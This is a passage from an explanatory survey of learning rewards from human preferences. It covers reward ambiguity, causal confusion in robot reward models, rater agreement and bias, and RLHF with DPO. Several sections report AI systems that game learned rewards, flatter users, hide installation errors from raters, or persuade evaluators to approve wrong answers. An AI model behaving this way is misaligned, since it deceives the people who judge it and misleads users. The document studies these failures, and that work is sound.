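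The inferred reward for throwing in the new building could be any number L. Let x be the reward for landing in the bucket and y the reward for landing on the floor. The demonstrations require only that x/2 + y/2 = 1, and the new building requires y = L, so x = 2 − L. With L = −1, this gives the second reward in the table. With L = 100, it gives −98 for the bucket and 100 for the floor, and the robot would keep throwing sponges on the floor.

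Skalse and colleagues prove this in general. For any function L(s, a) and any two environments, some reward fits demonstrations from the first environment and, in the second, has an average of exactly L(s, a) for every action whose results have different probabilities in the two environments. They prove it by solving the same pair of equations, which always have a solution if the two sets of probabilities differ.

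The theorem applies even when the difference is tiny, but the misleading rewards then have to be extreme. If 51% of throws in the new building land on the floor instead of 50%, the average reward there can be −1 only if the bucket's reward is 101 and the floor's is −99. A developer who can assume that all rewards lie between −3 and 3 knows that the average is between 0.96 and 1.04. The theorem is therefore more worrying for large changes than for a slightly inaccurate simulator.

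The theorem also requires that rewards can vary with the next state. If the reward depends only on the current state and the action, there is nothing to redistribute, and throwing must be worth 1 in both places. But this removes the ambiguity only by assuming that the next state doesn't affect the reward. If the owner minds sponges on the floor, that assumption is wrong and the robot will keep throwing them.

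The developer can instead ask the owner to compare two clips, one of a sponge landing in the bucket and one of a sponge landing on the floor. Under the first reward the owner chooses at random, and under the second they choose the bucket about 98% of the time (with β = 1). A handful of answers could therefore show which reward the owner has, which demonstrations in that room never would.

### High accuracy, bad reward

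With limited data, a reward model can also learn a cue that merely tends to accompany good behaviour, as the brake light accompanied braking. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, using simulated robot arms on three tasks: reaching a target, feeding a person with a spoon and scratching an itch. To get runs of varying quality, they made policies trained on each task's true reward act at random some of the time. A program then compared pairs of runs using the true reward. Each reward model learned from 52,326 comparisons, and the researchers then trained new policies on it for a million steps.

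| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward scored the worse policy above the better one, so poor training of the policies doesn't explain these failures. In the reaching task, for example, the worse policy scored 45.0 and the better one 3.4.

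In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun very fast, because fast movement was weakly correlated with high reward in the training data. In the feeding task, the spoon approached the mouth from the front in nearly all the recorded runs. The reward model learned to give higher reward for a smaller signed distance between spoon and mouth, so a spoon 20 centimetres past the mouth counted as −20 and scored better than a spoon at the mouth. As a result, the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head. Removing irrelevant inputs, such as the speed of the joints, helped a lot with reaching but not with feeding, because the reward model needed the misleading input.

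Accuracy on held-out comparisons did not reliably reveal these problems. Some reward models with 99.5% accuracy produced worse policies than others that were trained on less data and reached 98.5%. As in the brake light example, the misleading cues were still predictive in the held-out data.

Tien and colleagues also simulated noisily rational raters, and policies trained on their labels were far worse than policies trained on perfect labels. This seems to conflict with what Skalse and colleagues proved, but their theorem assumes that raters judge every pair repeatedly. With a limited number of answers, the noise probably obscures more about the raters' preferences than it reveals.

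Missing information can do even more damage. In a separate feeding test, the robot succeeded 97.3% of the time when the reward model received data on the food and 4.0% when it did not. Without that data, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time with the same limited inputs, so they were enough to do the task but not to learn its goal.

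This problem can also arise without comparisons. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) trained a network to predict exact rewards from images of an expert moving through a small grid. The true reward was 1 for reaching a goal block and 0 otherwise, and the network's predictions matched it closely. In a second grid with the same true reward, the network predicted about 0 for reaching the goal.

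### Training a second agent

A policy trained alongside a reward model can perform well even if the reward model is poor. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested for this in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* by freezing the finished reward model and training a new agent from scratch with it. They argue that if the reward can't train a new agent, the method has learned a policy but not really a reward function. That may be fine for a developer who only wants the policy, but not for one who wants to reuse the reward with a better algorithm or a different robot.

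Their main experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot whose true reward combines speed with a penalty for effort. A program supplied 2,000 noisy comparisons per run, and the first agent trained for a total of 1 to 8 million steps. For each length of training, the researchers learned ten rewards and trained five new agents on each. When the first agent trained longer, it ran better, but the new agents did worse.

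McKinney and colleagues suggest that this happened because the first agent, when trained for longer, soon ran well, so most of the comparisons were between two good runs. A new agent starts by flailing, and the reward model had been trained on few examples of that. This is the reverse of the Pong failure, where the labels covered only early play. The explanation is plausible but uncertain, and longer training did not have the same effect on new agents in a small grid world.

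### Judging outcomes or decisions

Comparisons can settle the question of the sponge only if the owner judges where it landed. The usual method assumes that people judge a clip by its total reward, but Knox and colleagues argue that they are more likely to judge how good its decisions were. In one of their examples, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall but ends before the crash, and another shows a car escaping a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward because nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would probably prefer the second.

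Knox and colleagues therefore propose that people judge a clip by its regret. If V(s) is the most reward that one can still expect from situation s, and actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is

V(start) − [total reward in the clip + V(end)].

Suppose a robot is five steps from a goal and loses 1 point per step. One clip shows it taking two steps towards the goal, and another shows it taking two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2. The first ends three steps from the goal, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The second ends seven steps from the goal, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. A model based on total reward predicts that people will choose between the clips at random, while one based on regret predicts that they will choose the first 98% of the time.

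The regret model averages over chance outcomes, so luck doesn't count. For example, someone who judges by total reward likes a clip of a person buying a winning lottery ticket, while someone who judges by regret still thinks the ticket was a bad purchase.

To find out which model fits people better, Knox and colleagues hired workers online to compare clips of a delivery vehicle on a grid. The vehicle gained 50 points for reaching its destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep and lost 1 or 2 per step depending on the road surface. *Models of human preference for learning in sequential tasks* reports a dataset of 1,812 comparisons. The regret model predicted the workers' choices better, and the rewards inferred with it led to better policies.

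The evidence favours regret, but the task was simple enough for people to recognise a good move. Someone who doesn't play chess can't judge a clip of a chess game by how far each move falls short of the best one. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge by either regret or outcomes, and that training or interface design can influence which they use. The contractors in the 2017 experiments, for example, were told to choose the clip in which better things happened, which may have pushed them towards judging outcomes.

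Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret always reveal the best policies for the environment they come from, even if the raters never make mistakes. In the gamble example, a rater who judges by regret prefers taking the gamble to refusing it if the win is 11, whether or not the gamble succeeded in the clip. But judging by regret makes comparisons useless in the sponge example. Both clips show the same throw, so their regret is equal, and the owner picks between them at random, whether or not they mind sponges on the floor. A developer who plans to reuse the reward in another environment should tell raters to judge the result.

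The success of methods based on total reward is surprising if people judge by regret. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (2024), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues explain that in that case these methods learn each action's "optimal advantage", which is 0 for the best action and negative for any other. Treating these values as rewards still leads to the best policy under the true reward, because the highest total comes from choosing an action worth 0 at every step.

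Errors in the learned numbers can spoil this. If the numbers add up to 0.1 for a walk round the table, a robot can collect 0.1 per lap forever, much like the boat in the lagoon. Errors can also make a policy seek or avoid the end of a task. Knox and colleagues reduced this problem by including clips that continue after the task ends, when all rewards are 0.

"Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward" applies the same idea to language models. RLHF usually treats each answer as a complete task, even when the conversation continues. This makes more sense if the score is an advantage, because an advantage already includes the answer's effect on the rest of the conversation. But an advantage is less useful than a reward in a new environment. If someone moves the table, the best route changes, but the old advantages still give the old route the highest score.

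### Ways to narrow the possibilities

Collecting data in varied environments addresses the transfer problem. Suppose the noisily rational expert also works in a second training room, where 80% of throws land in the bucket. Throwing is still worth 1 under the first reward, but it is worth 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 1 = 2.2 under the second. The expert would throw more often in the second room only if the second reward were right. For the feeding robot, the data would have to include runs that moved the spoon past the mouth.

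Combining two kinds of data can also rule out more goals than either kind does alone. Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens when each kind rules out some goals that the other allows. They add that most kinds of data leave similar goals possible within a single environment, so adding a second environment may help more than adding a second kind of label.

Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, propose getting more information from the comparisons themselves by letting raters call two options "incomparable" as well as equal, for instance when one car is faster and the other safer. Christiano and colleagues threw away pairs that raters couldn't judge, but here an "incomparable" answer shows that two goals conflict. The method requires the developer to know how many goals there are. Drago and colleagues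 also prove that no suitable model of such answers has a convex loss, so training can get stuck on a fit that isn't the best one.

Ratings on a fixed scale provide information that comparisons lack. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) considers reward models that estimate both an answer's average reward and how much people disagree about it. Comparisons alone can't determine both, because multiplying all the averages and standard deviations by ten leaves the predicted choices unchanged.

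Fang and colleagues solve this with two "anchors", questions about whether an answer exceeds a lower and a higher standard. Suppose "acceptable" is 0 on the reward scale, "excellent" is 2, and people's rewards follow a normal distribution. If 84% of people find an answer acceptable and 16% find it excellent, its average reward and standard deviation are both 1. With 69% and 31%, the average is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2. The method outperformed those it was compared with on four datasets where people's opinions were divided. However, the anchors in those experiments came from other reward models or from language models acting as judges, so the scale partly reflects how those models rate answers.

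Developers can also train several reward models, as Christiano and colleagues did, and check where their predictions differ. McKinney and colleagues trained several models in a grid with an inside and an outside half, where the agent earned reward for staying inside. The training data came from a first agent that rarely went outside, so a single reward model sometimes gave outside squares a higher reward than any inside square. Some new agents trained on a single model earned almost nothing. When the rewards from five models were averaged, every new agent did at least as well as the first one, because the models' errors about the outside partly cancelled out. Averaging helps less if all the models make the same error, and five models trained on the feeding data could easily all give a high reward for putting the spoon behind the head.

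Retraining can expose an error that all the models share, because a new agent may find it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies this test to hand-written rewards corrected using preferences. New agents did almost as well as possible in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. In glucose monitoring, however, the new agent did worse when it trained for much longer than the agent used during the repair. The researchers recommend retraining for the same number of steps as in the repair, but a developer who wants to find hidden errors has reason to train for longer. In these simulations, the true reward measures how well the new agent does. When nobody has written down the true reward, people have to watch the new agent and judge it themselves.

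## Checking the quality of the labels

People can make mistakes when they judge an agent or compare two answers from a language model. Their labels can have four kinds of fault, and collecting more labels fixes only one of them.

| Fault | Example | What more labels of the same kind do |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | A tired rater clicks on the wrong answer | The errors largely cancel out |
| Shared bias | Most raters pick the longer of two equally good answers | The reward model learns the bias more exactly |
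| Real disagreement | Some users want blunt advice, others gentle advice | The result still depends on who the raters are |
| Limited sight | The rater reads a clean log and can't tell that the program failed | The reward model learns to score appearances |

Two raters may choose differently because of random error or because they really disagree, and their choices alone don't show which. It is harder to notice when raters share a bias or can't see everything relevant to their judgment, because they may all agree.

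### How often raters agree

Ouyang and colleagues report that the contractors who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, compared with the 50% expected from random choices. A second group of raters, who supplied no training data, agreed on 77.3%, even though they had not taken the screening test that the first group passed.

Experts don't necessarily agree with each other more than other labelers do. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 experts compared 5,651 pairs of research reports, with three judging each pair. Two experts judging the same pair agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. Agreement was higher on law and science than on the arts and daily life.

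The researchers treat 71.4% as a practical upper limit on the accuracy of any model trained on these labels, and consider their own model's 65.68% close to it. But a model can predict an expert's choice better than another expert does. Suppose that on every pair, 82.7% of experts would choose one report and 17.3% would choose the other. Two experts then agree with probability 0.827² + 0.173² ≈ 0.714, but a model that always picks the more popular report matches a single expert 82.7% of the time. The limit is 71.4% only if the experts are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on all the others.

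| How the disagreement is spread | Two experts agree | Best accuracy against one expert | Best accuracy against a majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair splits the experts 82.7% to 17.3% | 71.4% | 82.7% | 92.1% |
| 42.8% of pairs are obvious, the rest are toss-ups | 71.4% | 71.4% | 71.4% |

Real data presumably fall between these extremes. The same calculation for InstructGPT's training raters puts the limit between about 73% and 84%. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on four fifths of the raters, the models predicted those raters' choices 72.4% of the time and the remaining raters' choices 69.6% of the time. So the models predicted a rater's choices about as well as another rater would, and may have had room to improve. The small drop in accuracy for the remaining raters suggests that the models learned little that was specific to the raters they were trained on.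 But all of these raters had passed the same screening test, so this doesn't show how well the models would predict other people's choices.

People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated some of their comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 cases. They were more consistent when they had first called one answer "much" better (73.9%) than when they had called it "slightly" better (58.6%). With 75 cases, the overall figure could be off by about 11 percentage points either way. Still, it is low enough that much of the disagreement between raters may come from their own inconsistency rather than from different values.

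Random errors make the majority's preference harder to detect, but they don't reverse it. Suppose 80% of people prefer the better of two answers, and everyone picks the answer they don't prefer 20% of the time, at random. The better answer still wins 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of comparisons, but a developer needs nearly four times as many labels to be equally sure that most people prefer it.

High agreement can also result from how the developer cleans the data. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a weighted kappa of 0.89 for a dataset of about 40,000 comparisons. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect. But the developers calculated it after keeping only the three most similar ratings of each pair and dropping pairs on which even those three were far apart. Suppose five people rate a pair from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the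 second is much better), and their ratings are −2, −1, 1, 2 and 2. The procedure keeps 1, 2 and 2, which all favour the second answer, and drops the two ratings that favour the first. This improves the data if those two people misread the question, but it hides a real disagreement if they wanted something different from an answer.

### Trusting, ignoring or inverting a rater

The simplest way to reduce random error is to ask several people about each pair. Stiennon and colleagues found that using the most common answer from three raters, instead of one rater's answer, increased agreement with the researchers' own choices from 72% to 77%. Using three raters triples the number of judgements the developer has to pay for.

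Another approach is to learn which raters to believe. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, give each rater k a trust value αₖ and fit it at the same time as the reward:

P(rater k prefers 1 over 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−αₖ(R₁ − R₂)))

Suppose the first clip's total reward is 1 higher than the second's. A rater with a trust value of 1 picks the first clip 73% of the time, as in the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. A rater with a value of 0 picks at random, so their labels have no effect on the reward. A rater with a value of −1 picks the first clip 27% of the time, and the program treats their choices as evidence for the opposite ones. This makes sense for someone who has misread the instructions and reliably picks the worse clip, since their labels contain as much information as a good rater's. The raters don't have to judge the same pairs.

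But the data can't show which raters favour the worse option, because reversing the sign of every reward and every trust value leaves all the predicted choices the same, just as Armstrong and Mindermann's wrong-headed driver behaves exactly like the rational one. Hosseini and colleagues resolve this by starting with equal trust in every rater and a reward of zero for everything, so that the first training step follows the majority. In simulations, the method found the right reward in all 200 runs when three raters were reliable and one favoured the worse option, but never when one was reliable and three favoured the worse option.

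In a simulated sweeping task with one such rater among four, robots trained this way succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 100% for robots trained on the true reward. Robots trained with a standard method that trusted all four raters equally hardly ever succeeded. These results are encouraging, but all the raters were simulated. Real people seldom prefer the worse option consistently, and when a simulated rater reversed its choices only some of the time, the first method mostly learned to give that rater little weight.

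More seriously, the method in effect judges raters by whether they agree with the majority. If three of four raters choose longer answers regardless of quality, the fourth, who reads carefully, will look unreliable, so trust values can make a shared bias worse.

### Preferring longer answers

It is hard to say when a preference for length is a bias. The raters in Stiennon and colleagues' experiment had a good reason to prefer longer summaries, which could cover more of the post. The reward model exaggerated that preference, and only the exaggeration was clearly an error.

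A preference for long answers in the labels can have large effects. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) trained language models with a reward based only on length, and this reproduced most of the improvement that ordinary RLHF had made over supervised fine-tuning. They measured improvement with simulated preferences, which may themselves favour long answers.

A developer can correct for length by adding it to the Bradley–Terry formula as a separate term and leaving that term out when scoring new answers. If raters pick the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, the extra length adds log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.4 points of reward, which the developer can subtract. But somebody has to decide which answers are equally good. If longer answers in the data are more complete, subtracting too much will teach the model to leave out useful detail.

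In *Preference Data*, Lambert thinks wordiness is easier to detect and reduce than sycophancy. He says sycophancy reflects issues within people that developers often don't think to cover in their instructions. A program can count words, but checking whether an answer flatters the user requires knowing whether the user is right.

Asking the original raters to evaluate the finished model won't reveal a bias they share. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) calls this practice "perilous" because training rewards the model for exploiting quirks of the labelling process.

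### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear instead of what is accurate or warranted. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for its origin in HH-RLHF, a collection of crowdworkers' comparisons that Anthropic had published. They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers by 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. They then fitted the formula

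P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σ αᵢφᵢ)),

where φᵢ is 1 if answer A has more of feature i, −1 if B does and 0 if neither does, and αᵢ is the feature's weight. The formula predicted 71.3% of choices it had not been fitted to, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer the crowdworkers preferred, though not always the best. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed the chance of being preferred by more than about 6%. Crowdworkers were also more likely to prefer truthful answers. Their labels therefore favor both truthfulness and agreement with the user, which conflict when the user is wrong.

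To test such conflicts directly, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote or generated several replies to each. The sycophantic replies were unusually persuasive because the researchers picked the best of 4,096 attempts. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored them higher than a plain correction for 95% of the misconceptions. A correction that also explained the mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply still won 45% of the time.

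Crowdworkers without internet access also usually chose the correction that came with an explanation, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The misconceptions weren't their own, so a wish for approval doesn't explain their mistakes. They probably couldn't tell which reply was true. Letting raters look things up might help with this, but telling them to ignore flattery wouldn't.

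Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, question how much of the blame human preferences deserve. They point out that agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophancy. Their AI grader rated how strongly each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid, and it matched the majority of three human judges in 92% of test cases. They applied it to three preference datasets, in each of which answers most often agreed equally:

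| Dataset | Preferred answer agrees more | Preferred answer agrees less | Gap | Gap when the user makes an invalid moral or interpersonal claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user stated a correct fact. This weakens the claim that people generally reward flattery. Chatbot Arena, where visitors to a public website vote on answers, is a worrying exception, with a gap of +14.2 for valid factual claims but +23.4 for invalid moral or interpersonal ones. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also note that a model trained mostly on valid claims may learn simply that agreement is rewarded.

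People asking about their own lives may be easier to flatter than hired raters. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 11,587 prompts. The models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Some of the prompts came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The team chose 2,000 posts whose writers other users had judged to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. The 49% figure is probably in percentage points, not a ratio, since the human rate for the Reddit posts was zero.

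Three experiments followed, with 2,405 participants in total. In two of them, people imagined being in a dispute and read either a sycophantic reply or one that disagreed with them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a model for eight turns. Those who talked to the sycophantic version felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Neither a less human tone nor knowing that the reply came from an AI significantly changed these effects.

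Participants also rated the sycophantic models' replies 9 to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to use such a model again, according to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*. They often described these models as "objective" or "fair".

This is strong evidence that users' own ratings can reward the wrong behaviour. OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic GPT-4o update in 2025 and blamed the sycophancy on giving too much weight to short-term user feedback. The study included only people living in the United States. Participants also often took neutral replies as approval, so the experiments had no truly neutral comparison, and it is unclear whether people were drawn to praise or put off by criticism.

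One remedy is to have someone other than the user judge the answers. Lambert says the AI researcher John Schulman inspired the question of whether to do this. Using a separate judge makes conversations harder to collect, because they have to continue in real time. Independent judges can still be fooled, as Sharma and colleagues' crowdworkers were.

### When people want different things

Suppose 60% of people get a benefit of 1 from answer A and 0 from answer B, while the other 40% get 0 from A and 10 from B. If everyone picks the answer they prefer, A wins 60% of comparisons, and a reward model fitted to them scores A higher by log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.4. But the average benefit is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for A and 0.4 × 10 = 4 for B.

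Comparisons favour A because each one counts equally, however strong the person's preference. This would change if people with weak preferences often made mistakes. Under noisy rationality with β = 1, the 60% would pick A only 73% of the time, the others would almost never pick it, and A would win just 44% of comparisons overall. Discarding labels marked "slightly better", as *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did for its tests, could also change the result, because only the people who strongly prefer B would remain. Data cleaning can therefore determine whose preferences count, even when it looks routine.

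In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied what a standard reward model learns from such data. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't available to the reward model, such as who the rater is or which standard they apply. They proved that, with enough data, the reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often, on average, it beats the others.

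The Borda count can produce surprising results. Add an answer C that is worth −1 to the 60% and 5 to the 40%, and suppose the developer collects equally many comparisons of each pair:

| Answer | Worth to the 60% | Worth to the 40% | Average benefit | Comparisons won, A and B only | Comparisons won after adding C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 60% | 60% |
| B | 0 | 10 | 4 | 40% | 70% |
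| C | −1 | 5 | 1.4 | – | 20% |

Everybody prefers B to C, so B wins all of those comparisons and moves ahead of A, even though nobody has changed their mind about A and B. The reward model's ranking of A and B therefore depends on which other answers the developer happened to include.

The average benefit isn't a neutral standard either. Using it means assuming that a benefit of 10 to one person is ten times as large as a benefit of 1 to another, which comparisons can't establish. If the developer asked people how strongly they felt, those who wanted to influence the result would have a reason to exaggerate.

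Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest predicting a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. A wide range is a sign that something hidden is affecting the choices. The developer can then avoid answers that some people would find very bad, even if those answers have a high average score. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) also tries to preserve disagreement, by keeping the share of raters who preferred each answer. This requires at least two labels per comparison, but one of the datasets it uses had only one label for most comparisons. When there are few raters, a split vote may also just be the result of a mistake.

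The developer could instead train a separate model for each group. In the example with A and B, giving each group the answer it prefers raises the average benefit to 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 10 = 4.6, which is higher than giving everyone the same answer. But each group's reward model then has fewer labels to learn from. Dividing the data among ten equal groups makes the random error in each estimate about three times as large. The developer also has to know which group a user belongs to, and separate models don't help when a single decision applies to everyone.

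Personalising answers can also encourage sycophancy. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching user profile directly before a question increased inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. The study tested added context, not separately trained reward models, but both give a system information about what a particular person likes. It may be right to answer in a person's preferred style, but not to tell them something false because people like them tend to believe it.

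### Judging without seeing everything

A rater who shares the developer's aims and makes no mistakes may still reward the wrong behaviour because they can't see something important. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem. In one of its examples, an AI agent installs software and a person judges its work from the log. The agent can hide error messages, so the log looks clean even when the installation has failed.

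Suppose working software is worth 10. An agent that shows its errors succeeds 60% of the time, so its work is worth 6 on average, and a rater who reads the log estimates this correctly. Another agent hides its errors and so misses chances to fix them. It succeeds only 50% of the time, so its work is worth 5 on average. But if the rater assumes that a clean log means a 90% chance of success, they will value the second agent's work at 9, and training on their judgements will favour that agent.

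The general argument starts from an identity:

rater's estimate = true value + overestimation − underestimation

If the policy with the highest estimate isn't the best one, it must cause more overestimation than the best policy, less underestimation, or both. Lang and colleagues call an increase in overestimation "deceptive inflation" and spending effort to prevent underestimation "overjustification". An agent overjustifies, for example, when it fills the log with evidence of success that the user would rather have done without. An agent can do either without intending to deceive anyone.

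A developer who knows what raters believe when they see a given log can sometimes infer the true reward. Lang and colleagues show that in other cases the reward remains ambiguous even if the developer knows those beliefs exactly. For example, if a sticky table and a clean one always look the same in photographs, comparing photographs can't show how much the owner minds stickiness.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) looked for this problem in experiments with human evaluators, who had three to ten minutes to judge either an answer about a long text or a computer program. After RLHF, the models persuaded the evaluators more often but weren't correct more often. The share of wrong answers that evaluators approved rose by about 24 percentage points for questions about texts and 18 for programs. Some of the trained models' incorrect programs were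 harder to read and passed the tests that evaluators wrote.

A developer could mistake this for progress. Suppose half of all answers are wrong, and evaluators approve 70% of the correct ones. If the share of wrong answers they approve rises from 40% to 64%, overall approval rises from 55% to 67%, even though the answers are no better. The short time limit probably made the evaluators easier to fool, but people who are paid to label thousands of answers also have limited time.

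The program that learns from the labels can also lack information. The reward model for Tien and colleagues' feeding robot, for example, had no data on the food. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) analyses a learner that has to infer hidden facts, such as a user's goal, from what it observes. One part of the paper's upper limit on the error in the learned reward shrinks as comparisons accumulate. Another part depends on how well the learner infers the hidden facts, and collecting more comparisons doesn't reduce it.

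### Better raters, more time and help from AI

Using expert raters is an obvious remedy when ordinary raters don't know enough to judge the answers. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues required raters to have a relevant degree for science questions, work experience for programming questions, and fluency in the language for questions in other languages. Reward models trained on the data scored about ten percentage points higher than earlier ones on two standard tests. But the dataset was also larger and more varied than its predecessor, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from the raters' expertise.

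Experts can recognise an error in a legal argument or a program, but they have no special authority over what other people should enjoy. This may be why the experts who compared research reports agreed more on law than on the arts. Experts are also expensive and harder to find than other labellers, which limits how many comparisons a developer can collect.

People can agree much more often when they take time to discuss their judgments. In Stiennon and colleagues' study, researchers who judged summaries separately agreed on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest. When they discussed the comparisons, they agreed on about 95%. Discussion lets people point out details that others have missed, but it can also lead them to adopt the view of whoever argues best, and we can't tell from the agreement rate which happened. Discussing every pair would also make each label many times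 more expensive, so discussion is more practical for checking a sample of other people's labels.

AI assistance could help raters notice problems they would otherwise miss. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a model to write critiques of computer code. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time, and it caught more bugs than paid reviewers did. The model also reported bugs that weren't there, but people working with it reported fewer false bugs than it did alone and caught about as many real ones. This is good evidence that assistance helps raters check code, where someone can eventually establish whether a bug is real. It is weaker evidence for tasks like judging advice on a quarrel, where a biased assistant might pass its bias on to every rater.

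Developers can also have AI models label the data. In *TaP* (2025), human raters agreed with one another on nearly 80% of 300 examples, AI raters agreed with one another on more than 90%, and a human and an AI agreed on at most 90.33%. If two people agree 80% of the time and every question splits people in the same proportion, a rater who always gave the most popular human answer would match a single person about 89% of the time. That is close to the highest human–AI figure, so AI labels may be a good way to reduce random error.

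They are less useful against shared bias, because AI raters may agree when they have learned from similar text and make the same mistakes. Wang and colleagues note that GPT-4, which labelled some earlier datasets, prefers its own answers and those of models trained to respond like it. They also report that GPT-4 chose correctly in only 86.0% of cases on a standard test, well behind the best reward models trained on human labels.

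The instructions given to an AI rater can also add bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote scoring rubrics around 20 values, such as empathy and social harmony, selected because they tend to make an AI judge favour sycophantic answers. They trained a small language model on rubrics that emphasised these values and, for comparison, on rubrics that suppressed them. After 1,000 training steps, emphasising the values had increased inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points. Emphasising randomly chosen values sometimes increased it and sometimes reduced it. The increase is modest and comes from a single small model, but a developer wouldn't have noticed it by checking whether the AI raters agreed with one another.

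## Optimising the learned reward

After fitting a reward model to people's labels, a developer trains a policy to score well on it. This step can go wrong even if the labels are good, because the reward model is most accurate on answers like the ones people compared, and training moves the policy away from those. Most developers therefore penalise the policy for moving away from its starting point, as Stiennon and colleagues did when they trained a model to write summaries.

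### Reward minus a penalty

Let x be a prompt, y an answer and r(x, y) the reward model's score for that answer. The starting policy π₀, also called the reference policy, is usually the language model after supervised fine-tuning. Training searches for the policy π that makes

E[r(x, y)] − λ · KL(π, π₀)

as large as possible. KL divergence measures how far the new policy's answers have moved from those of the reference policy:

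KL(π, π₀) = E[log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))].

Both averages are over the prompts and the answers that π generates. The divergence is 0 if the two policies are identical and large if π often generates answers that π₀ would almost never generate. λ sets the penalty for each unit of divergence.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) explains that the penalty keeps the policy near the answers on which the reward model is accurate. It also stops the policy from giving the same high-scoring answer every time. Because text consists of separate tokens, a program can't directly follow the slope of this objective, so developers usually use reinforcement learning.

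The best policy under this objective has a simple form:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / λ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to 1. The formula resembles noisy rationality, except that it starts from the reference policy's habits instead of treating all options alike. Suppose the reference policy gives answer A 90% of the time and answer B 10% of the time, and the reward model scores B one point higher:

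| Price of divergence, λ | Probability of B | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely high | 10% | 0 |
| 1 | 23% | 0.07 |
| 0.2 | 94% | 1.96 |
| 0.1 | 99.96% | 2.30 |

A large penalty slows the policy's response to a difference in score equally, whether B really is better or the reward model has made a mistake.

### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the formula also works backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

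r(x, y) = λ log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + λ log Z(x).

So every policy is the best one for some reward, and the probabilities of its answers reveal that reward, apart from Z(x). Computing Z(x) would mean adding up a term for every possible answer, which is hopeless for text. However, the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt, and Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels. If a rater prefers y₁ to y₂, the difference is

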